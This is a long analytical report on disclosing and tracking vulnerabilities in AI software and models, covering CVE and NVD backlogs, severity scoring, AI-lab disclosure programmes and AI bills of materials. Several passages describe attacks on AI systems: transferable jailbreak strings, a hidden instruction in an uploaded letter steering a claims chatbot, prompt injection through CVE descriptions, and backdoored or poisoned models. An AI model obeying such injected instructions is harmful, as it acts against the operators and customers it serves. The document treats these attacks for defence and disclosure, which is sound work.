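The main objection is that publication also helps attackers. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) studied this in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, using records of attacks on honeypots, computers that researchers set up as bait. Attacks spiked after vendors released patches for previously secret flaws. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, cites a later finding by Bilge and Dumitras that attacks can increase by several orders of magnitude after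 disclosure.

Both effects are probably real, and the best deadline depends on how likely attackers are to find the flaw by themselves. Waiting for a good patch does little harm if they almost certainly won't find it, but if they probably will, the delay mainly keeps defenders uninformed. AI strengthens the case for publishing sooner because it makes attackers more likely to find the flaw, but it also makes publication more dangerous for users who are slow to update.

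### Flaws that several AI components share

A coordinator must know whose products have the flaw to invite the right vendors, and this is difficult for AI serving software because projects copy code from one another. Oligo Security traced one example in *ShadowMQ* (2025). Some inference servers used ZeroMQ, a messaging tool, to pass data between their parts and decoded it with pickle, an unsafe format also used in many model files. An attacker who could reach the connection could run code on the server.

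Oligo found this pattern in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024, and Meta replaced pickle with a safer format. Oligo later found almost the same code in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server. The SGLang file had a comment crediting vLLM as its source. Oligo published the wider pattern more than a year after Meta's fix, and in the meantime anyone who read the Llama Stack advisory could have searched for the copies.

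A bill of materials would not have revealed the connection, because it normally lists packages, not copied passages of code. It would be better for the coordinator to search public code for the unsafe pattern before the first advisory, and to invite every project that has it. Similarly, when a flaw reflects a pattern across many projects, Anthropic tries to notify all of them and give them the support they need before it publishes.

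Agent tools present a related problem because they have many small makers and few people to coordinate those makers. *Exposed by Design* (2026) tested servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to tools. The author checked the high-confidence findings by hand and wrote 68 advisories. When the study appeared, 19 were public and 49 were still under a 90-day embargo.

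Models can share a flaw even when their makers have shared no code. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used small open models to find strings of text that made those models answer harmful requests. The same strings often worked on hosted models that the researchers could not inspect. They succeeded in up to 66% of attempts on Google's PaLM 2 but only about 2% on Anthropic's Claude, so a provider can't assume that a flaw in a rival's model affects its own equally.

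The finder still has to report such a flaw to each provider separately. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* called for a process through which model developers would tell one another about significant risks and ways to reduce them. The case for keeping a flaw secret until it is fixed is fairly strong for the largest hosted models, since only a few companies run them. Open-weight models are harder to protect this way, because their developers can't update copies that people have already downloaded. If no provider can fix the flaw, an embargo can only give them time to build filters and limit what the models are allowed to do.

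### AI labs and the backlog of fixes

In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave a group of large US companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding vulnerabilities. The partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, used it to search their own software and open-source projects. This goes further than an ordinary embargo because the partners got a tool for finding thousands of flaws, rather than early news of one. Anthropic at first required them to keep their discoveries confidential. It relaxed this rule after critics argued that the restriction would leave smaller organisations exposed, according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*.

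Mosk compared the Glasswing companies with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic doesn't allow to use its models. The Glasswing companies more than doubled their published vulnerabilities relative to the Chinese firms, an increase of about 36 per company per month, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers used within a month of publication fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4% before the launch, but the number of flaws that attackers used did not change. The share would fall even if the model had only found flaws that no attacker would have used. This is good evidence that the extra disclosures did not help attackers, but weaker evidence that users became safer. Mosk also can't see whether users installed the patches.

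Large companies have security staff who can handle more reports, but open-source projects often don't. Anthropic's public counts show how far these projects have fallen behind on reports. The May figures below come from a copy of Anthropic's dashboard that Openwall (2026) posted, and the November figures come from Anthropic.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
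| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of patched flaws doubled in five months, but the number of unpatched ones tripled. The figures are not perfectly comparable across dates, because Anthropic removed many duplicates from its November totals (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026).

Another backlog forms before reports go out. Outside security firms have confirmed 6,009 findings, but maintainers have received only 1,862 reports checked this way. Some of the remainder are duplicates, but Anthropic acknowledges that many confirmed flaws are waiting because it and its partners lack the capacity to report them. The disclosure deadline starts only when the maintainer receives a report, so no deadline limits how long these flaws can wait. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, found that Anthropic's records include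 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

Anthropic also publishes a hash of each finding, a string of characters that identifies it without revealing anything about the flaw to attackers. Once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can check whether they match what it recorded earlier and hold the company to account for what it knew.

The labs disagree about how much pressure to put on maintainers. Project Zero now finds several vulnerabilities a week in software where it used to find a few a year, and it no longer has time to negotiate over each one. It will therefore publish on the set date, with narrow exceptions, even if the flaw is relatively minor or the vendor has no fix. It is also moving to a 30-day deadline. Vendors warned that an immediate cut would expose unfixed flaws. They also feared that companies would fix Project Zero's findings ahead of worse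 ones, or give up on deadlines they could not meet. In response, Project Zero chose to shorten the deadline in steps.

Anthropic's new deadlines of 30 and 45 days are more flexible. Anthropic may grant another 14 days to a maintainer who is making progress, and it tries to agree on a manageable pace before sending many reports to one project. OpenAI sets no deadline. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), it usually publishes only with the maintainer's consent, but it can publish without consent, or inform a coordinator, if there is credible evidence of attacks or the maintainer doesn't respond. Having no deadline is easier on volunteer maintainers, but it removes much of the pressure a fixed date creates and leaves downstream companies with no date to plan around.

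Anthropic has not always enforced its own 90-day deadline. Some serious flaws that it reported longer ago than that are still secret. Anthropic is now giving their maintainers another 30 days and will start publishing the reports in January 2027. If a flaw still has no patch by then, users will have to protect themselves another way, such as by turning off the vulnerable feature.

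## Public databases of known flaws

On publication day, news of a flaw has to reach thousands of companies that took no part in the embargo. Few read every maker's advisories. Most run a scanner, a program that compares the software on their computers with public databases of known flaws. If a database leaves out a flaw or lists it under the wrong product name, these companies may never hear of it.

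### One flaw in the public record

The Langflow flaw's number, CVE-2026-33017, comes from the CVE Program, which began in 1999. CISA pays for the program, and MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, runs it. More than 530 organisations assign the numbers, each within its own area, according to Nextgov/FCW's *A crucial cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026). These CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) include software vendors, research groups, national agencies and GitHub. Open-source maintainers can request a number from GitHub while they draft an advisory, and AI packages commonly get their numbers this way.

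The CVE Program's public entry, *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), describes the flaw and links to the advisory on GitHub. The description gives 1.9.0 as the fixed version, but a supplementary part of the entry, which CISA usually fills in, labels a link to release 1.8.2 as a patch. Someone who followed that link could have installed 1.8.2 and thought the problem was solved.

The US standards agency NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which copies new CVE entries within about an hour. NIST's contractors then "enrich" the entries with details such as a severity score and the affected versions, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026). The contractors write product names in a standard format called CPE so that a scanner can match them to the products a company uses.

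Two more databases cover open-source packages. The GitHub Advisory Database holds maintainers' advisories under GitHub's own identifiers (GHSA-vwmf-pq79-vjvx for Langflow), and GitHub uses it to alert developers whose projects depend on a vulnerable package. OSV, which Google started, gathers advisories from GitHub and many other sources into one format. Both identify a package by its name in the registry, such as "langflow" on PyPI, so a scanner can check a list of installed packages without translating the names into CPE. Neither requires a flaw to have a CVE number. OSV also has records of malicious packages, which the CVE list mostly leaves out.

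CISA then added the Langflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) list. CISA adds a flaw only if it has a CVE identifier, there is reliable evidence of attacks, and users can take some clear action. The dates below come from the CVE entry, Techzine's *Langflow RCE flaw exploited within hours, CISA warns* and the European database GCVE (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
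| 17 March | Langflow's advisory appeared |
| 18 March | Attackers began looking for vulnerable servers, about 20 hours later |
| 25 March | CISA added the flaw to the KEV list |
| 26 March | CISA added its own assessment to the CVE entry |
| 8 April | Deadline for US federal agencies to deal with the flaw |

The KEV list is useful because it leaves out the many flaws that nobody attacks. But a company that waited for the Langflow flaw to be listed would have acted a week after the attacks began. The two-week deadline was standard at the time, but in June 2026 CISA told agencies to weigh several factors instead. The most dangerous flaws may now need action within days as a result, while some minor ones can wait for the next major upgrade.

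### Severity scores

Most databases rate severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, an analyst answers eight questions about how hard the flaw is to attack and how much damage an attack does. Each answer has a fixed value. For a flaw that anyone can attack over the internet, with no login, no special conditions and no help from a user, the calculation is:

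- Ease of attack: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89
- Damage, if the attacker gains full control of the software: 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) = 5.87
- Score: 3.89 + 5.87 = 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8

If the attacker needed an ordinary user account, one of the 0.85 values would become 0.62 and the score would fall to 8.8, moving the flaw from "critical" to "high". Version 4.0 of the standard uses a different method and gives the first case 9.3, the score Techzine reports for Langflow.

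Severity scores depend a lot on who assigns them. When the Office of Inspector General had its own evaluators score vulnerabilities independently, their scores were consistent only 12% of the time. NIST replied that its analysts train for several months and that it double-checks every score. Even so, a company that first patches everything scored above 9.0 is using a fairly arbitrary cutoff.

AI tools add to the problem. Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA said at a CVE Program (2026) forum in July that AI-assisted reports can overstate severity, especially when a model produces the score directly. Models may do better when they judge each CVSS question separately. *VLAI* (2025) presents a small language model that estimates a severity category from a flaw's description when no official score exists yet. It was right for about 83% of past entries, which is good enough for deciding what to look at first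 but leaves about one in six in the wrong category.

### More entries than NIST can process

The NVD kept up with new entries until February 2024, when its contract for enrichment lapsed and the work nearly stopped. NIST hired a new contractor and announced that it would clear the backlog by the end of September. That would have required processing about 6,200 entries a month, but NIST has never processed more than 5,000. The backlog grew from about 13,000 in June 2024 to more than 27,000 at the end of 2025.

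The contract lapse explains only part of this. Submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to NIST (2026), and in the first three months of 2026 they were nearly a third higher than a year earlier. NIST enriched nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any previous year, but 48,171 new ones were added that year. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a forecast of 70,135 new entries for 2026, made before Anthropic announced Mythos. At its 2025 pace, NIST would enrich about 60% of them.

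NIST therefore stopped trying to enrich every entry. Since 15 April 2026 it has prioritized flaws on the KEV list, flaws in software the federal government uses, and flaws in "critical software" as defined by a 2021 executive order. Other flaws still appear in the NVD, but NIST has not scheduled them for enrichment. It also moved the entire backlog from before March 2026 into this unscheduled category. NIST acknowledges that its criteria may miss some high-impact flaws, and users can email it to request enrichment of a particular entry.

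Suppose the insurer's chatbot uses a small agent tool that falls outside all three classes, and a researcher finds a serious vulnerability in it. The flaw can still get a CVE number and a description, and it will probably have a severity score, since nearly 80% of CNAs included scores in their submissions by August 2025. But NIST may never add the CPE name. A scanner that relies on the NVD would then report nothing, and the insurer would see the same clean result as a company that doesn't use the tool. *NIST Wants to Modernize the NVD* (2026) points out that auditors who work from scanner results could make the same mistake.

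The effect of losing NVD data depends on how the insurer installed the tool. If it came from PyPI, a scanner that reads OSV or GitHub's advisories can find it by its package name, so the loss is a nuisance at most. If a contractor copied the code from GitHub, or the tool came inside another product, the package name may not appear in any list the scanner can read.

The tool could still gain priority by reaching the KEV list, but only after someone has attacked it. NIST can be slow even then. The inspector general's office reviewed 226 flaws that CISA had listed before NIST had analysed them, and NIST took longer than one weekday to enrich 34% of them.

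Some AI software has no entries in the CVE list. *Fast Decisions, Hidden Risks* (2026) collected 1,359 flaws from 523 code repositories of applications that use System One models, a recent class of AI models. It found no relevant CVE entries, perhaps because there had been too little time for formal disclosure. Most of the flaws also had no published severity score, so the study used its own ratings of the likely damage. A company that runs one of these applications can't learn about its flaws from an official database, though a missing entry does little harm for the many small projects with few users.

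Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security, a security data company, argued at the CVE forum that people should not treat the growing list as a catastrophe, because CVE is a naming system and only a small share of the entries need urgent action. He is probably right about the risk. But a company can only find the urgent flaws in its own software if it can match the entries to the software it runs, and several speakers at the forum said product names are a weak point.

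The program is also changing who may assign numbers. In August 2026 Cybersecurity Dive reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received temporary CNA status for flaws that their models discover in certain software. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets the conditions for an initial six months. The labs must provide reproducible evidence, and a human must validate each finding. They may not number flaws in products whose vendor is a CNA. Other suppliers can choose a CNA, but if no CNA has published an entry after 72 hours, the lab can. The pilot should get flaws numbered faster, but it doesn't relieve the shortage of people who enrich the entries and will probably give them more work.

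### The funding scare of April 2025

The numbering system had a different weakness because it depended on a single contract between CISA and MITRE. The contract was worth $57.8 million, according to The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE*. In April 2025, MITRE warned that it was about to expire with no renewal in place. CISA used an option to extend it for 11 months, and the program continued without interruption. A CISA official later said that an internal contracting review had briefly delayed the renewal.

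The CVE program's funding looks safer now. According to CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026), CISA and MITRE have renegotiated the contract, and in January 2026 the program's board heard that there would be "no funding cliff" in March. Board member Pete Allor understands that the program used to compete for whatever was left in CISA's budget and now has a guaranteed place in it. But MITRE has refused to show the contract even to a board member who asked repeatedly, so outsiders can't check how long the funding will last.

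Two members of Congress proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill that would have written the program into law and created a 15-member board to set its policies. The House Rules Committee did not select the amendment for a vote. CISA liked the idea of a legal basis but worried that detailed rules would make the program slower to adapt. The program therefore still has a single federal sponsor, and no law requires that sponsor to keep funding it.

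### Alternatives to a single list

The scare led several groups to prepare alternatives. Some CVE board members launched the CVE Foundation, a non-profit that could take over the program. Krebs on Security's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025) quoted their announcement, which raised concerns about a global resource depending on one government sponsor. With the funding restored, the foundation is reconsidering its role. Allor, one of its founders, told CSO Online, "Why wrestle the horse to the ground when I can use it bridled?"

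The European Union's cyber agency, ENISA, runs the European Vulnerability Database. If the US CVE Program stopped, the database would keep the old entries available, but it could not easily replace the supply of new ones because it relies on CVE numbers. ENISA has also overseen a group of European CNAs within the CVE Program since November 2025, and it wants the same top-level status as CISA and MITRE.

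GCVE, which Luxembourg's computer emergency team CIRCL started, lets participating organisations assign numbers without getting them from a central body. It keeps the digits of existing CVE numbers, so the Langflow flaw is GCVE-0-2026-33017. As a simpler precaution, VulnCheck reserved blocks of CVE numbers so that it could keep numbering flaws for a while if the CVE program failed.

The main argument against rival numbering systems is that an identifier for a flaw is only useful if everybody uses the same one. If four databases numbered flaws independently, there would be six pairs of lists to reconcile. A company could count one flaw twice if it missed a match, or dismiss a new flaw as already fixed if it matched two different flaws by mistake. The problem would be worse for AI packages than for most others, because their entries are already spread over GitHub, OSV and the NVD.

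It seems best to have several organisations that can issue numbers and publish entries, but only one set of numbers. GCVE's reuse of CVE digits and ENISA's growing role in the CVE program both fit this approach, but a separate European identifier might not. CSO Online reports early discussions about amending the EU's Cyber Resilience Act to refer to an ENISA identifier instead of CVE. That would protect European companies from another scare over US funding for CVE, but it would also create the matching problem unless every ENISA number had an exact CVE equivalent.

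### Plans to rebuild the NVD

In August 2026 NIST published a request for information on modernising the NVD for the age of AI, with comments due by 13 October. Its questions cover seven areas, from how companies set priorities to what the NVD should become. NIST asks which tasks suit AI and which need human review, and whether the current identifiers, product names and severity scores are sufficient for an "AI-driven environment", according to ANSI's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era* (2026).

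NIST's *Shaping the NVD for the Future* describes V-etalon, a tool in development that uses AI to help enrich entries, and an update to the CPE naming scheme. Automation could clear a backlog that human analysts can't, but *NIST Wants to Modernize the NVD* warns that a model could invent plausible version ranges, which scanners would treat as correct. It also warns that attackers, who can influence the text of CVE descriptions, could use them to inject instructions into the model. The article recommends that NIST publish error rates and mark which details a human has reviewed. Marking reviewed details seems particularly important, since a wrong version range can do more harm than a missing one.

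In *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek responded to NIST on behalf of the Institute for Security and Technology and the Software Safety Institute. They proposed four structural changes to rebuild the whole CVE ecosystem, not only the NVD. There is a good case for that wider scope, because most of an entry's content comes from CNAs, which NIST doesn't control.

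Zabierek and Lord (2026) argue in *Introducing the Software Safety Institute* that responsibility for safety belongs with the makers of software, who are in the best position to prevent harm. The same reasoning applies to data about flaws. Langflow's maintainers, for example, can find out exactly which versions have a flaw, while a NIST contractor has to work it out from public information. But many AI components come from volunteers, who will need tools that produce a good database entry with little extra effort.

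### Whether a model can have a CVE identifier

These reforms would help with vulnerabilities in AI software but much less with model flaws. The CVE Program defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that breaks a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability. It is unclear whether a chatbot that gives dangerous advice breaks any of these guarantees.

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues against assigning CVE numbers to model flaws. It compares a model to a database that leaks data because an application passed on an attacker's query. The database worked as designed, and the developer has to fix the application. Similarly, a model that follows a hidden instruction is doing ordinary inference, and the application around it should have limited what it could do. NVIDIA adds that nearly all models are open to the same families of attack, so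 a CVE number for one model would give users nothing to act on.

The comparison works well for the insurer, which can fix its problem by removing the chatbot's permission to approve claims. The claim about families of attack is weaker. In experiments by Zou, Wang and colleagues, the same attack strings worked far more often on one company's model than on another's. A company choosing between the two would want to know about this difference, even if both models belong to a class with a known weakness.

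NVIDIA allows one possible exception, for deliberately backdoored weights. A number would be useful here because the weights are a specific file that people can find and delete. A scanner could recognise an exact copy by its hash, but it would miss fine-tuned versions, since any change to the weights changes the hash.

Developers of hosted models also limit which flaws they list. OpenAI (2025) doesn't assign CVE numbers to jailbreaks or hallucinations, and it generally doesn't reserve them for flaws on its own servers. The usual justification for omitting server-side flaws is that customers have nothing to install. But a customer may still need to know that other people could have read its data during a certain period, and without a public entry it depends on the provider to tell it.

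Flaws involving a model's behaviour get CVE numbers when they occur in a product. Longpre and colleagues cite two early examples. In CVE-2019-20634, Proofpoint's email filter revealed enough about its scores for an attacker to build a copy of the model and write emails that got past it. In CVE-2023-29374, a prompt injection could make a computer running LangChain, a package for building AI applications, execute an attacker's code.

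The Common Weakness Enumeration, a separate MITRE list that sorts software weaknesses by type, now has a category for products that let outside text pass as instructions to a language model. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* lists 19 vulnerabilities in this category. The latest, from October 2026, is in GitLab, a platform for software developers, and its entry gives the affected versions, as entries for other bugs do.

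The working rule is roughly that a prompt injection can get an identifier if it lets an attacker do something the product should prevent and a new version of the product can stop it. The CVE Board (2025) discussed a draft playbook on AI flaws that similarly places most problems in the applications and few in the models themselves. Under this rule, a flaw in claims software that many insurers install could get an identifier, but the same flaw in a chatbot that one insurer built for its own website probably would not.

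### Scoring behaviour that varies

Even if the hidden instruction in the uploaded letter had an identifier, the analyst would still have to score a flaw that works only some of the time. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) argues that flaws in machine learning models, unlike ordinary software bugs, have to meet thresholds of statistical validity.

If each attempt has a one in 20 chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

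| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 59 | 95% |

A vendor that tried the letter 20 times would therefore have a 36% chance of never seeing it work, and might wrongly reject the report. It would need 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the flaw at least once. A fraudster can also keep trying, although the insurer might notice dozens of strange letters from one customer.

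CVSS has no field for a success rate. The closest is the question about special conditions, which has only two answers. In the earlier example, changing that answer lowers the score from 9.8 to 8.1, whether the attack works half the time or once in a thousand attempts. Next to the score, a database could publish the counts of attempts and successes requested in FLARE-AI, along with the model version, settings and date. The date is important for hosted models because a provider can change a model without changing its name.

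### What the AI databases record

Several databases cover what the CVE list leaves out, but their entries describe different things.

| Database | What an entry describes | What the insurer could learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MITRE ATLAS | A method of attacking AI systems, or a real case of its use | How attackers hide instructions in documents, and how to limit the damage |
| AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) | A weakness in a model, dataset or AI system | Whether anyone has reported a problem with the small model it downloaded |
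| AI Incident Database | An event in which an AI system did harm or nearly did | Whether chatbots at other companies have caused similar losses |

ATLAS helps a security team decide what to test. Its entries aren't tied to a particular product, so they stay useful after a product changes, but a company can't use them to determine whether it has to act today. The AI Incident Database records what happened to people, mostly from news reports, which often don't name the model or its version.

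AVID is the closest thing to a CVE list for models. Each entry has its own identifier, and the database covers performance problems as well as security ones. But *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counted only 40 public vulnerability entries, 13 from 2022 and 27 from 2023, while the CVE list gained more than 48,000 in 2025 alone. AVID also focuses on problems that originate in a model's development and doesn't currently cover those that arise once a company is running it. If the insurer searched AVID for its sentiment classifier and found nothing, the most likely explanation would be that nobody had submitted a report.

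## Finding out who uses an affected component

An advisory about Langflow is no use to the insurer unless someone there knows that the chatbot runs on Langflow. In a small company, the security team can ask the developers. A large company may have hundreds of applications, many built by contractors who have since left, so it needs a scanner and an accurate list of components for the scanner to check.

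### Matching a flaw to a product

1. The maker of a product generates a bill of materials, usually with a tool that reads the project's files. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* asks for the name, version, producer and licence of each component, and for links that show which components need which others.
2. The list gives each component an exact identifier. For Langflow from PyPI this could be pkg:pypi/langflow@1.8.1, in a format called package URL. CISA now also asks for a hash of the file, which would expose an altered copy of version 1.8.1.
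3. The component's maker publishes an advisory that software can read, for example in the Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF). A scanner compares the versions in the advisory, or in a database such as OSV, with the identifiers in the bill of materials.
4. The maker of the finished product can add a Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) statement, which gives a product, a vulnerability and a status, as *Vexed by VEX tools* (2025) explains. The usual statuses are affected, not affected, fixed and under investigation. A product may be "not affected" because it contains the package but never runs the faulty code.

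Suppose a financial group runs 1,000 applications, and someone finds a flaw in one function of textfeed, an invented package. The flaw affects versions 2.0 to 2.3. The package is in 120 of the applications. Of these, 45 have an affected version, and nine of those 45 use the faulty function. An engineer needs two hours to check one application.

| Who gets the alert | Applications | Share truly exposed | Checking time |
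| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 0.9% | 2,000 hours |
| Users of textfeed | 120 | 7.5% | 240 hours |
| Users of versions 2.0 to 2.3 | 45 | 20% | 90 hours |
| Users of the faulty function | 9 | 100% | 18 hours |

Real scanners usually check only a component's version, and their results can be worse than in this example. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou, 2025) studied 2,414 open-source projects and reviewed the scanners' alerts by hand in 16 of them. Of the 113 reported vulnerabilities, 104 (92%) were false alarms, mainly because the project never ran the faulty code. Analysing which functions a project calls removed 62% of the false alarms. Scanners can't yet do this automatically for most flaws, because the main databases often don't record the faulty function in a form that software can use. Sixteen projects is a small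 sample, and the false-alarm rate could be quite different for AI products.

A VEX statement can spare the customer this last step, but only if the customer trusts it. *S3C2 Summit 2024-08* (2025) reports that participants at a government summit in August 2024 pointed out that the large companies leading the way in producing VEX statements benefit from declaring their own products unaffected. Some participants wanted audits and a public record of statements that turned out to be wrong. The public record seems especially useful because customers can't easily check claims about code they have never seen.

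Scanners can also apply a correct statement too widely. *Hidden Dependencies and Component Variants in SBOM-Based Software Composition Analysis* (2026) gives the example of an application that contains one library, which uses a second library with a flaw. If the first library's maker declares its use of the second one safe, the statement covers only that use. The application may also call the second library directly, and a scanner that suppressed every alert about it would hide a real problem.

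### Packages that nobody chose

Narrowing down the alerts only works if the bill of materials is complete. In the textfeed example, suppose 40 of the 120 applications have the package only because another package needs it. A bill of materials that lists only the packages developers chose themselves would miss those 40. If the nine exposed applications are spread evenly, three of them would never get an alert, which is worse than a false alarm because nobody would be prompted to check them.

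A lock file largely solves this problem. It records the exact version of every package in an installation, including indirect ones. When Zhou and colleagues gave lock files to two popular tools, both produced identical and complete lists of names and versions. But only 23 of the 243 Python projects in the study already had a lock file. The researchers' script could create one for 19% of the remaining Python projects, compared with 96% for projects in Rust, another programming language. Python's low rate matters for AI because most AI software is written in Python. However, the script used only one Python tool, and the researchers expect that others would create lock files for many of the projects where it failed.

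The 2021 version of the US guidance required only top-level components. CISA now asks for components at every level and suggests listing code copied from another project as a separate component. Such entries would have revealed the connection between the inference servers that copied unsafe code from one another, if the developers had recorded the copying.

### What an AI bill of materials adds

An ordinary bill of materials lists the code that loads a model but often omits the model itself. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now both cover AI. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026) dates SPDX to 2011. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes the separate profiles for AI models and datasets added in SPDX 3.0.

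| Information | SPDX 3.0 | CycloneDX |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | An AI package entry, with architecture, training details and known risks | A machine learning model entry, with a model card |
| Training data | A dataset entry that the model links to as "trained on" | Datasets listed in the model card |
| Parent model | A "descendant of" link | A list of ancestors |
| Licence | A link to the licence | A licence field |

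Nguyen and colleagues attribute many developer-reported security problems to complex dependencies and the black-box nature of AI components. These fields help people understand the dependencies but not how a model behaves.

They also leave out some information that matters for security. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) found that, as of October 2025, neither standard had dedicated fields for three common changes to a model: compressing its weights, attaching an adapter (a small set of extra weights that changes its behaviour), and altering its tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces the model reads.

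In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a longer list of voluntary elements for an AI bill of materials, including the hash of the weights, the source of each dataset, security controls and the system's uptime. The list puts a model's ancestry in a general description, along with its capabilities and limitations. A person can read that description, but a scanner needs a separate field with an exact identifier to find every descendant of a bad model.

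### How complete the records are

The largest measurement so far comes from Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*. They used an open-source tool to build a bill of materials from the public page of each of the 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads.

| Information | Models that had it |
| --- | --- |
| Name, version and package URL | 100% |
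| Licence | 73% |
| Datasets | 39% |
| Training settings (hyperparameters) | 25% |
| A description with real content | 0.2% |

The average bill of materials scored 54 out of 100 for completeness, and even this overstates how complete they were. Every model got 20 points for required fields such as the serial number and the format version, which the tool can fill in itself. Nearly every model also got credit for having a description, but only 211 of the descriptions were more than placeholder text. The score doesn't measure whether the information is true. But the tool could only use what was on the page, so a publisher who wrote a bill of materials by hand could do much better.

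These records are good enough for an alert about one named model. They are much less useful for an alert about a poisoned dataset, because 59,398 of the models list no datasets. Some of those models surely used the poisoned dataset, and nobody could find them by searching.

### Models that lose their ancestry

The parent model is also often missing. Hugging Face has a field for it, but filling it in is optional and nobody verifies the entry. *modelDNA* (2026) cites an earlier finding that more than 60% of the models on the site have no documented parent.

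Hashes don't fill this gap. Suppose somebody discovers a backdoor in a model from which others have made 20 fine-tuned versions. People often quantise models, storing each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller computer. If each of the 21 models is available in unquantised form and three quantised forms, there are 84 files with different hashes. An advisory that gives the hash of the original model file would match only one of them.

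A more promising method is to compare the models' weights. Fine-tuning usually changes them only slightly, so a model still resembles its parent. *modelDNA* counts at least ten papers from 2024 to 2026 that describe signals of ancestry that survive changes such as fine-tuning, merging and quantisation. Its own method samples each model's weights to make a fingerprint, then compares the fingerprints.

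This can even work for merged models, which people make by averaging the weights of two or more others. If a weight is 0.2 in model A, 0.6 in model B and 0.32 in the merged model, the merged model is probably 70% A and 30% B, since 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.32. A single weight could match by chance, so the method finds the proportions that best fit the whole sample of weights. It was tested on merges whose recipes are public.

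*modelDNA* treats a false accusation as the worst mistake such a tool can make. That is reasonable for a dispute over who copied whose model, but for a warning about a backdoor it is probably better to accept some false matches, because checking a model needlessly does much less harm than running a backdoored one. Even a correct match doesn't prove that the flaw is present, since fine-tuning may have weakened or removed it, but the owner can use matches to decide which models to test first.

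### Hosted models that change without notice

The insurer has no file to hash for its hosted model, so the provider can change the model without the insurer noticing. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) measured how often this seems to happen. The researchers sent 189 hosted models from 10 providers a short request every hour for more than four months, and recorded the probabilities each model gave to possible next words. They flagged a change when these probabilities shifted sharply between one set of 24 requests and the next.

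The researchers found 37 suspected changes, affecting 29 of the 189 services. Of these, 34 were in open-weight models. The hosting company chooses the serving software and the level of quantisation for these models, so a service may be less stable than customers expect from public weights. The researchers had no record of actual changes to check their findings against. When they asked two providers, Lambda and Nebius AI, both declined to give details, though Nebius AI said it makes changes regularly.

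Many providers don't reveal these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) avoids the need for them by using prompts on which a model is almost undecided between two answers, so even a tiny change in the model can change its answer. The method costs about one-thirtieth as much as the alternatives, and the researchers demonstrated it on 131 services. The insurer could run such a test daily. It would learn that something had changed, but not whether the provider had fixed a flaw or introduced one, so it would still need the provider to publish dated version numbers.

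### Whether to require the lists

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act makes a bill of materials compulsory for many products, but the United States has relaxed its requirements for government suppliers. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew its rules requiring the government's software suppliers to attest to secure development practices. *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026) called those rules "unproven and burdensome". Agencies must still keep an inventory of their software and hardware, but each agency decides whether its contracts require a bill of materials.

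Part of the industry disagreed about the burden. Steve Lipner, who heads the software security industry group SAFECode, wrote in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that the group had not found attestation especially burdensome, because any company with a mature security programme would already do most of the work. This is weaker evidence for AI components, since many of their makers are volunteers or start-ups with no such programme, and attesting to good practices is a different task from listing every component. Customers also have work to do, and a MITRE paper by Chase, Christey Coley and Zuk, *Considerations for Managing Challenges in Software Bill of Materials (SBOM) Data Normalization*, covers just one part of it, making data from different sources consistent.

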